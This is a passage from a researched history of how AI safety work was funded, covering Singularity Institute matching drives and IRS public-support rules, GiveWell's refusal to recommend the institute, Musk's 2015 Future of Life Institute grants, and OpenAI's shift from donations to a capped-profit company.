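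Some supporters gave a large share of their income or savings. One donated $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account, after giving 26 percent of gross income the year before. Another gave £300, a tenth of the pay from a summer internship. Google and Microsoft employees could also have their companies match their gifts.

Small gifts still added up slowly. In 2011 the institute's page on Causes, a fundraising service linked to Facebook, had collected a total of $9,606.01. Louie Helm, who organised fundraising, noted that this was less than an animal rescue charity in Romania had raised. A few days before the end of that year, an appeal for $100,000 had reached only about a fifth of its target.

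### Does matching bring in more money?

Economists have tested matched appeals by sending different letters to randomly chosen people. In the best-known experiment, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List worked with a liberal political charity in the United States to write to about 50,000 of its past donors. A third got an ordinary appeal. The rest learned that another donor would add one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave.

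Letters that mentioned a match raised 19 percent more per letter, not counting the matching money, and the share of people who gave rose by 22 percent, from about 1.8 to 2.2 percent. A three-to-one match raised no more than a one-to-one match, which suggests that donors weren't responding to the "price" of helping. They may instead have taken the match as a sign that the charity was worth supporting, or felt that it made this a good time to give.

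Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul reached a result less favourable to matching in *Matched Fundraising* (2011). They sent letters to people who attended the Bavarian State Opera, asking them to support a project for children. People who gave after receiving a plain letter donated about €74 on average. Those told that another donor had already given €60,000 donated €132, while those told that the donor would use this money to match gifts one for one donated only €92. The charity would have raised the most by announcing the large gift and asking people to add to it.

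This suggests that the institute might have done at least as well by announcing that Thiel had given $100,000. However, neither experiment involved a little-known research group. Many of the institute's supporters also enjoyed working out exactly what effect their money would have, so they may have paid more attention to the terms of a match than opera-goers did.

#### Would the matching donor have given anyway?

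In the discussion below *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, one supporter asked why the backers, who regularly supported the institute, would not simply give the rest of the money at the end if the drive fell short of its limit.

Suppose someone gives $100 to a matched drive, and *q* is the probability that this gift causes the backers to give the institute another $100. The institute's expected gain from the gift is then $100 × (1 + *q*). Telling donors that they can double their impact assumes that *q* is 1. If the backers would have paid in any case, *q* is 0 and the gift adds only $100. *q* is also 0 if other people would have filled the drive without this gift, because the backers would still have paid up to their limit.

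One backer replied with what they called a "totally non-binding" plan for $1,100 of spare money. If the drive reached only 80 percent of its limit, the backer would give 80 percent of the $1,100 and spend the rest on a party. Another participant argued that even donors who intended to keep their word had reasons to set a deadline, because deadlines make people act and a successful drive makes the organisation look good.

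Thiel's 2007 gift is better evidence than these promises. He offered up to $200,000, the drive fell short, and the tax returns record $125,000. He seems to have withheld at least some of the money, as a conditional match requires. One supporter guessed that he used the drive to test the institute's popularity and gave less afterwards because the result was poor. If so, small donors were influencing the institute's largest donor as well as earning his matching money. But nobody knows whether Thiel saw it that way, and by 2010 he was giving twice as much as in 2007.

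### The tax rule that made small gifts valuable

Small gifts that added little to the institute's budget also helped it remain a public charity, which required passing a test of broad support. By 2011 it had told supporters that it was "running short on public support".

The IRS tests a charity's public support over five years, the current tax year and the four before it. A charity passes if at least a third of its total support comes from the public. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total. The excess still counts toward the total, so a very large gift makes the public share smaller. Money from government bodies and most other broadly supported charities is exempt from the 2 percent limit.

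A charity's public share is the sum of its donors' gifts, counting each donor only up to 2% of the charity's total support, divided by that total support. The table applies this to two charities that each received $3 million from private donors over five years. For each charity, at most $60,000 from any one donor counts as public support.

| | Charity that relies on one donor | Amount that counts | Charity with many small donors | Amount that counts |
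|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $2.2 million | $60,000 | $1 million | $60,000 |
| Two donors of $300,000 each | $600,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Small donors | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Total | $3 million | $380,000 | $3 million | $1.58 million |
| Public share | | 12.7 percent | | 52.7 percent |

The charity with many small donors passes easily. The other fails the one-third test, but its public share is above the 10 percent minimum for asking the IRS to consider other circumstances, such as whether it makes a real effort to attract public support and whether its board represents the public. A charity that passes in one year keeps its status for the next, which gives it time to find more donors. A charity that keeps failing becomes a private foundation, and its rich donors can deduct less of what they give.

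The rule made small donors more important than the size of their gifts would suggest. If a charity has one very large donor and many small ones, the small gifts have to make up at least 31.3 percent of the total, because the large donor supplies the other 2 percentage points of the required third. Each $100 in small gifts therefore allows the charity to accept about $219 from the large donor and still pass. Without the small gifts, a large donation from Thiel could have put the institute at risk of failing the test.

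A matched drive suited this rule well. If one person matches everyone else's gifts dollar for dollar, the others provide half of the money, so the public share is at least 50 percent as long as none of their gifts is above the limit. The institute could ask Thiel for a large sum and raise the small gifts it needed to balance his in the same appeal.

### Donors who kept quiet

Yudkowsky thought that the institute lost small gifts because its sympathisers were bad at encouraging one another. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), a LessWrong essay, he compared two fundraising appeals. At the synagogue he attended as a child, the rabbi and the treasurer said how much money they needed, and members called out pledges from their seats. Years later, he wrote an appeal for an unnamed nonprofit, evidently the Singularity Institute, and sent it to mailing lists full of programmers and science fiction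 readers.

People on the mailing lists immediately began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the nonprofit's mission, and others suggested richer people it could ask but didn't offer to ask them. Meanwhile, gifts were arriving through PayPal, some with enthusiastic notes, but none of those donors mentioned their gifts on the lists. Donors who read the discussion the next day found only arguments against giving.

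Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which people felt clever when they disagreed and slightly embarrassed when they agreed. He thought supporters should speak up as readily as opponents, though he did not want to silence critics. His explanation of why the discussion looked so negative is convincing, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the institute was short of money, because some of the critics may have been right, and one cannot tell from the essay how many of them would have given in friendlier company.

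The institute's supporters took the advice seriously. *SIAI* cited the essay and urged donors to "stand up and be counted". In the 2011 summer drive, people posted the exact amounts they had given, and others thanked them. One donor gave a third of a thousand times pi, or about $1,047. Public pledges also partly served the same purpose as an expert's endorsement of a grant proposal, because readers who could not judge the theory of Friendly AI could see that other people had thought about it and donated.

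### Thiel's second thoughts

Thiel later said that the institute had turned into something different from what he thought he was funding. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of his talk at the Oxford Union. He recalled that when he first became involved, people knew that a machine as intelligent as a person might be dangerous and would take a lot of work to make friendly, but the general mood about AI was still "positive utopian". He said the institute was pushing "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", and that its view was that progress should go faster and people should be "a little bit careful".

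By 2015, when Thiel got back in touch with many of the people involved, he felt they were no longer trying as hard to advance AI. He said the project had "devolved" into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought its members had moved from transhumanism, the wish to improve human beings through technology, to something closer to Luddism, and now wanted to slow AI down.

Thiel said a post Yudkowsky published in April 2022 had confirmed his suspicion. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want), and that his organisation should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Thiel read part of the post aloud to his audience as proof of how far the group's outlook had changed.

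In the talk, Thiel explains why he lost faith in the institute, but not when he made his last gift. His memory of its early aims is also selective, because the institute openly put safety before speed while he was supporting it. Its policy that risky projects must first be proved safe dated from 2004, before his first match. The 2007 drive he backed was for "safe, stable" systems, and his own statement in the 2011 appeal was about keeping AI from being hostile.

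Still, his impression was understandable. Yudkowsky's first plan had been to build a seed AI as soon as possible, and the Summit, where Kurzweil was a regular speaker, presented the Singularity largely as something to look forward to. Thiel had said he wanted to support a forum. After the institute gave up the Summit and changed its name to MIRI, it concentrated on mathematical research into AI safety, which brought far less of the public excitement Thiel had wanted to create.

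In 2000, Yudkowsky feared that donors who liked the idea of the Singularity would lose their nerve when it came close, but Thiel later came to believe that the researchers had lost their nerve instead.

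## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute, 2010-2012

While Thiel was providing a third or more of the Singularity Institute's income, the charity evaluator GiveWell told its readers that it did not consider the institute a strong choice for donations. GiveWell investigates charities in detail and recommends only a few. At the time it worked mainly on global health, where it could weigh the cost of each life saved against the evidence that a programme worked. One regular reader put GiveWell's limit at roughly $1,000 per life.

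GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky questioned the institute's staff and supporters over two years and at each stage published his reasons for not recommending it. This is the best-documented refusal by a humanitarian evaluator in this field, and it carries more weight than a relief charity's silence would.

### A blog post and an interview

Karnofsky gave his first opinion in June, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post for readers who had asked about the institute. He thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and was sorry that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think a donation to the institute would do much good. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

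In the comments, a reader asked how a charity for people alive today could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky accepted the point as stated. But none of the many proposals he had discussed for reducing such risks had convinced him that it would do more for humanity's survival than everyday good works, which leave the world with more money and skills to face any danger. He was also bothered that the arguments would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved.

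In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and others there. They said the institute had no immediate plans for more money than the roughly $500,000 it already spent each year, though they liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and promising recruits. They added that if they ever had the right theory and team to build a Friendly AI, the project might cost several million dollars a year.

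Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors, so he turned to what to tell its existing donors. He asked, in stock analysts' terms, whether the institute was a "hold" or a "sell". He agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would be hugely valuable, but he doubted that this team could affect the outcome. He knew little about AI research himself, and the people who knew more seemed either to ignore the institute's arguments or to disagree with them.

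Karnofsky wanted to see "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people had tried and few had managed. Patents, scientific publications and commercial products would count. The Singularity Institute's staff replied that Flare, the abandoned programming language, might have qualified if Yudkowsky had not decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were trying to publish more in academic journals, but were wary of patents and products because general knowledge about building AGI could help someone else build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software, and they disagreed about whether the risk was worth taking.

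His request was reasonable for an outsider who could not judge the theory. But work on products can crowd out work on AGI, as Goertzel had found at Webmind.

Some supporters later complained that Karnofsky had interviewed the wrong person. Louie Helm, the institute's fundraiser, thought someone who ran a visitor programme could not speak for the institute's finances. Karnofsky answered that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, had arranged the meeting, and that both Vassar and the chief operating officer had corrected the notes. In January 2012 he added that the institute's representatives had since implied that it could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

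### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky and the staff did agree about one argument. Some supporters had told him the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He called this a case of "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle Yudkowsky had posed in 2007. The name plays on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God.

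In the puzzle, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if the victim refuses. Suppose the victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real. If the stranger threatens a quadrillion people, the expected number harmed by refusing is still 1,000, so paying seems worthwhile. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can threaten more people.

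The staff said that they did not use this argument themselves, though others might use it on the institute's behalf. They thought the institute's chance of making a difference was much better than tiny.

Karnofsky objected to unsupported probabilities, not to all long shots. He said he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. But he argued that people cannot reliably tell one chance in a billion from one in a trillion trillion, so they may pick a number that is far too high because they cannot imagine one low enough.

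Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who commented on the 2010 post, replied that a voter in an American swing state may have about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks that voter is the victim of a Pascal's mugging. He added that people can be confident that a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value. Karnofsky said he could not name any such minimum for the institute's success. Voting is a weak comparison because researchers can estimate a voter's influence from polls and past elections, and the institute had no comparable data.

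### Adjusting an estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, published in August 2011, Karnofsky explained why he distrusted rough estimates even when nobody was making threats. One of his examples compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, although it is lower.

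BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at 3.66, the average score on the site. A beer with three five-star reviews would therefore score 3.97, while one with a hundred would score 4.88.

The site's average is a simple example of a "prior", a belief held before seeing the evidence on a particular case. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value the same way. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

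Suppose the value of charities follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how widely they vary. Someone estimates that a new charity has a value of *e*, and the likely error in that estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *t*. The best guess is an average of *m* and *e* that gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

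adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Suppose *m* and *s* are both 1, and someone estimates the new charity's value at 1,000. If this is little more than a guess, with *t* also 1,000, the adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001, so the donor should regard the charity as almost exactly average. If the estimate comes from careful research and *t* is only 10, the adjusted value is (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 10.9, which is much better than average but still a small fraction of the estimate.

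Karnofsky applied the formula to the mugger by setting *m* to 0 and *s* to 1, and by assuming that the likely error was as large as the claim itself. A claim of size *X* is then worth *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. But a victim who only allows for a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is false values it at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as the claim gets bigger.

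This result depends on the error growing with the size of the claim. If *t* stays at 10 in the earlier example, raising the estimate from 1,000 to 2,000 nearly doubles the adjusted value, to 20.8. The assumption is reasonable for a mugger who invents numbers, but not for every researcher who reports a large estimate.

Amodei meant the formula to show why rough estimates mislead. He did not expect anyone to apply it to real charities, because people can seldom measure its inputs. He also doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that reduced poverty, since most of the proposed technological threats seemed too distant or too poorly understood for anyone to work on yet.

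### Heavier tails and smallpox

The bell curve has very thin tails, so it treats extreme values as practically impossible. With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it leaves almost no chance that any charity is worth 1,000, however good the evidence. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but thought this was the wrong curve for Pascal's mugging. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, argued that the record of past charities had already disproved the bell curve.

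A heavier-tailed prior allows for rare, extraordinary successes. As a toy example, suppose 9,999 in 10,000 charities have a value of 1 and the other has a value of 1,000. The table shows how a donor should adjust an estimate of 1,000 under each prior.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value under the bell curve | Adjusted value if one charity in 10,000 is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a guess) | 1.001 | 1.16 |
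| 200 (a rough study) | 1.02 | 963 |
| 10 (a careful study) | 10.9 | 1,000 |

The two priors lead to almost opposite conclusions about the rough study, mainly because their shapes differ. Even a bell curve with the same average and spread as the second prior would give an adjusted value of only 3.6. A mere guess counts for little under either prior. Ord and Shulman were right that the bell curve discounts charities with decent evidence too heavily, but the institute could offer hardly any evidence of its chances.

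Shulman also thought that a prior with heavier tails could make Pascal's Mugging a problem again. Scientists usually prefer simple theories, and a world in which one action affects a trillion people may be almost as simple to describe as one in which it affects ten. A prior based on simplicity would therefore not rule out enormous payoffs. He pointed out that such a prior would also raise the value of other good works. Vaccinating African children, for example, might slightly improve humanity's chances of survival. He and Karnofsky did not settle which kind of prior was right.

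Helm exaggerated one of Shulman's arguments into the charge that a GiveWell of a century earlier would have opposed paying to eradicate smallpox. Shulman replied that he had said only that Karnofsky's example priors would have more or less ruled out successes on that scale, not that GiveWell would actually have rejected them. The comparison also makes the institute's case look stronger than it was. A century earlier, doctors had already been vaccinating people against smallpox for more than a hundred years, so a donor could have seen that the vaccine worked and doubted only whether it could reach everyone. The institute's donors had no comparable evidence, because nobody had yet made a superhuman AI friendly.

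### Do ordinary donors avoid uncertain charities?

Economists have found in several experiments that people give less when their gift has a greater risk of achieving little. This could be caution, but Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people also use risk as an excuse to keep their money.

Exley recruited 100 Stanford University students and first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each one valued as much as $10 for themselves. The main analysis covers 57 students, who needed an average donation of $17.30 before they would give up the $10. It excludes 42 who would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation, and one whose answers were inconsistent.

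These students then chose between certain payments and lotteries that might pay nothing. A 5 percent risk that the Red Cross would get nothing reduced the value they placed on its lottery by 8 percent when the certain payment also went to the Red Cross, but by 32 percent when it went to themselves. They tolerated risk more when doing so favoured them. A 50 percent risk of getting nothing reduced the value they placed on a lottery for themselves by about half when the certain payment also went to them, but by only 40 percent when it went to the Red Cross.

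Exley got similar results when students chose between money for themselves and money for another student. In later laboratory work, people used unknown odds as an excuse about as readily as known ones.

If people with real savings behave as the students did, a charity whose chance of success nobody can state gives reluctant donors a good excuse not to give. This might help explain why so many of the institute's sympathisers gave nothing. It does not explain GiveWell's refusal, because Karnofsky was comparing one charity with another, not deciding whether to keep his own money. When the students made that kind of comparison, they treated risk to the charity much as they treated risk to themselves.

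### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

By 2012 GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause, so the institute was no longer outside its scope. In May, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna were among those who had read a draft. GiveWell stood behind the refusal, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

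Three of his objections concerned AI. He argued that an AI built to maximise some formal measure of human good would be extremely dangerous, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. He put the chance of disaster in that case above 90 percent, reasoning that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would work out the best action and carry it out. A very intelligent tool could give people enormous help without acting on its own, and might help them design a safe agent.

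Finally, he thought the institute's predictions required too many specific things to happen. Narrower AI programs might change the world so much that earlier theories about Friendly AI became useless. He had earlier told Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who supported the institute, that some of its work was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected the work to have no effect, but thought that if it had any, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

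His other objections concerned the organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, answered them that summer in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute had published a great deal but had not clearly answered his main objections | Partly true, but clear writing took money and people with rare skills |
| It lacked impressive endorsements | Generally true, and it had not tried very hard to get them |
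| It set few measurable goals and avoided testing its own abilities | Tests were important where possible, but developing products would distract from research |
| Its staff believed they were unusually rational without good evidence | They had often overrated themselves, but success in life was a weak measure of rationality |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI | It had to find supporters and a few million dollars a year before it could form a research team |
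| The 2009 theft had cost it 22 percent of that year's budget | It had won court judgments against two former employees and now checked its accounts more closely |

The theft and the lack of measurable goals were most directly relevant to funding, because donors need to know that their money is safe and whether it is achieving anything. Endorsements mattered to donors who could not judge the research themselves. Karnofsky did not find Thiel's support convincing, because he had never heard Thiel endorse the theory of Friendly AI and suspected that Thiel was more interested in the Summit or in ambitious technology generally. Thiel's later account of what he thought he was funding suggests that this suspicion was right.

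Karnofsky also thought that withholding money from the institute would probably help its mission more than giving, because it would push the staff to improve, though he could see a case for leaving it with some funding. He considered reducing existential risk a promising cause, but did not think a group was worth supporting just because it was the only one in its field. Donors who cared about the cause could put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better organisation.

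### What the institute conceded and disputed

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the post and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser rejected the advice to withhold money. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one, because it already had donors, staff and experience with an unusually awkward subject. Improvements also cost money and did not excite donors. The institute needed money to produce the results Karnofsky wanted to see before recommending it, a problem that had also held back Flare in 2001.

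Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that a tool that displays its plans would be safe only if people could understand them. If it recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might not be able to check what the resulting protein would do. He concluded that designing a safe tool would need much the same experts as designing a safe agent, and the institute wanted to employ them. He also denied that software naturally stops at giving advice, since factory robots and share-trading programs act without human approval. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent because agents are more powerful. He was right about the incentive, and AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

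Karnofsky replied that these answers broadened the institute's mission, and that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. Donors can check whether a group has completed one narrow task, but they have to trust the judgement of a group that promises to do whatever will reduce the danger from AI. He had not seen enough to justify trusting the institute in this way.

In the discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one reader said that most people on LessWrong already held Karnofsky's views. Another had often heard that the institute was a good place to give, and found the critique very persuasive. One reader donated $3,000 in response to Muehlhauser's reply, and another gave $1,100.

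The theft led to a discussion about whether charities benefit from disclosing such losses. One commenter knew of a charity that had lost more and told nobody, because donors would have punished it for the theft and given it no credit for honesty. Someone from the institute replied that its board had expected donors to react this way but reported the theft anyway, partly because it felt it owed them honesty and partly because people who steal from charities often move from one to the next until somebody reports them.

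### What changed

The institute had begun to reform before Karnofsky's post appeared, so the changes were not all due to him. It had compiled monthly financial reports since December 2010, and by May 2012 it also had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and a donor database. It merged some of its bank accounts, and at least three staff members checked them regularly. It also promised to honour donations earmarked for a bookkeeper and an outside audit.

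When a comment below Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, suggested that earlier improvements could not have happened without more money, Muehlhauser disagreed. He wrote that many of them came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that when he called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky protested that he had never meant to blame everything on a shortage of funds. Muehlhauser's account is unusually strong support for Karnofsky's criticism because he had the most to lose by agreeing with it.

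The institute also narrowed its work, which partly answered the complaint that its activities were far from its goal. It helped to set up the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that took over the training in clear thinking, and it gave up the Summit. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* records a discussion in October 2013 with Karnofsky, who later changed his mind about the institute and supported grants to it. By then the institute was holding technical workshops, and Yudkowsky planned to write up a list of open problems for other researchers to work on. Muehlhauser said the staff were also trying grant writing to see whether it worked. Yudkowsky had named foundations as the best hope for early money in his first plan, more than thirteen years before.

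## Elon Musk's gifts of 2015 and the limits of donation

Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, put money into two AI projects in 2015. In January he promised $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, most of it at universities. In December he helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory meant to build AGI. The $10 million was enough to bring dozens of research teams into the field. OpenAI eventually raised more than ten times as much from donors, but by 2017 its founders had decided they could not reach their goal on donations.

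### An open competition for safety research

Musk gave the $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks. The institute had just held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes a statement in which Musk said he was giving because leading AI researchers had called safety important. The Singularity Institute had gone for years without such endorsements from leading researchers.

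The Future of Life Institute distributed the money through a call for proposals. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first round. Small teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a new research centre could ask for up to $1.5 million. The research had to make AI safer or more beneficial, not just more capable.

Applications opened on 22 January, according to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016). Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. A panel invited the most promising to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them and chose the winners. Musk's money was held in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the grants on the institute's advice. Musk had no formal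 role in choosing the recipients.

This process resembled a science agency's peer review, which tends to mark down risk, but the institute told reviewers to consider the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. An unlikely project could therefore win funding if its success would matter enough. The institute did not require applicants to have published on the subject before. It also warned that a good candidate for this money would generally be a poor one for the NSF, DARPA or a company's research budget, and vice versa.

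Nearly 300 applicants responded, and 37 projects, roughly one in eight, won a total of about $7 million. The average grant was about $190,000. The largest by far, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI policy run jointly with Cambridge. That was almost as much as Peter Thiel's foundation gave the Singularity Institute in total.

Many of the winners were established academics. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, proposed to study how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or request human help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Stuart Russell at Berkeley worked on systems that learn what people want by observing their behavior. Others studied legal liability, employment and autonomous weapons.

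The older organisations also received some money. Benja Fallenstein won a grant for MIRI's research on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Anna Salamon, a former Singularity Institute researcher, received $111,757 for the Center for Applied Rationality to teach AI researchers to think more clearly.

Open Philanthropy supplied the part of the $7 million that did not come from Musk. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff followed the competition closely, decided that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. The added money also eased a problem with Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project drew only on the first year's allowance, so the institute could not fund short projects and still spend its whole budget.

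### Whether academics would do the work

In 2015, nearly 300 people or teams applied in less than six weeks, which shows that plenty of academics would apply for money to study AI safety once somebody offered it. The lack of money had evidently been part of the reason for the lack of university research, which a funder in 2010 might have taken as a sign that no serious scientist thought the subject worthwhile.

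Applying took only a 300-word summary, though, which is weak evidence of interest. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the proposals were good overall but found far fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the institute's estimate. Some strong teams from leading institutions dropped out before the second round, possibly because the institute had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and a 15-page proposal seemed like too much work for that amount. The competition also funded little work on deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI progress that followed.

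Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results after a year and a half. Grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried that some researchers were using the label "safety research" for work they would have done anyway.

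Open Philanthropy's staff also made a rough guess at which grants had made a difference. Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Six grants for policy and strategy and eight to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, might well have funded work that would have happened anyway. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they had not studied the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy also had a reason to judge the competition favourably, because it had helped pay for it and had since hired one of the people who ran it, but this makes its doubts more believable.

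Dario Amodei's part in the review is a small example of how one enthusiast can change a panel's choices. Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 proposals that its staff believed would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced to later review, where the panel could still reject them, and four won grants.

The competition may have influenced public funders too. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals. If so, a few million dollars of private money helped make the subject respectable enough for a government agency to fund.

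### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI wanted to build AGI and share the benefits, rather than pay other people to study its risks. Sam Altman, who became its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, originally planned to raise $100 million. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes Musk's emailed reply that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1 billion and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

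The founders announced the $1 billion as a commitment from backers including Musk, Altman, Thiel, Amazon and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but they never received most of it. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's case for a new corporate form, puts the cash donations at $137 million, less than 14 percent of the announced sum. TechStory gives a total of $133.2 million from the nonprofit's tax returns through 2021, and reports that YC Research, one of the listed backers, gave nothing. Google and Microsoft also provided at least $50 million each in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon provided $1.8 million.

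| OpenAI's finances as a nonprofit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's original target | $100 million |
| Commitment announced in 2015 | $1 billion |
| Cash donations received in total | About $137 million |
| Fundraising goal for 2018 | $100 million |
| Raised in 2018 | Just under $50 million |
| Estimated cost of building AGI, as of 2019 | About $10 billion |

Musk's contribution to OpenAI was smaller than he once said. TechStory reports that he reduced his claim from $100 million to $50 million. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts it at $38 million, and OpenAI says only that it was below $45 million. Other donors gave more than $90 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* names the game developer Gabe Newell, Hoffman's foundation, and Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) among the largest.

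For the first two years, however, OpenAI depended on Musk. Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that Musk had complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash. If Musk had given most of his $38 million by then, that share implies that everyone else had given only about $16 million. Musk said that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who had not even visited the office, and that famous people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. When Musk suspended his payments during an argument about control, Hoffman had to cover salaries and running costs.

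### What computing was expected to cost

OpenAI's founders at first believed that progress depended mainly on excellent researchers' ideas and less on supercomputers. A charity could hope to pay for such researchers. In early 2017 the founders tried to calculate how much computing an AGI might need and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. By 2019 they thought the total would be on the order of $10 billion, about 400 times what Goertzel had asked for in 2010.

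Musk and OpenAI's other founders considered several ways to raise the money. In January 2018 Musk agreed to a plan to sell $10 billion of crypto tokens, but both sides lost interest by the end of the month. Goertzel's SingularityNET had held a far smaller token sale the year before. Musk also proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board that February. In December he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

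In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed papers that began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the mission came before profit.

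The company raised more than $100 million in its first round and $1 billion from Microsoft a few months later. The nonprofit shrank as staff moved to the company, and its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 (Fortune, 2026).

The cap was meant to settle in advance, by contract, the conflict over profit that had deterred Yudkowsky from seeking investors. It lasted about six years. At the end of 2024, OpenAI said that it again needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares. It completed the switch to ordinary shares in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

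### Could donors have paid for it?

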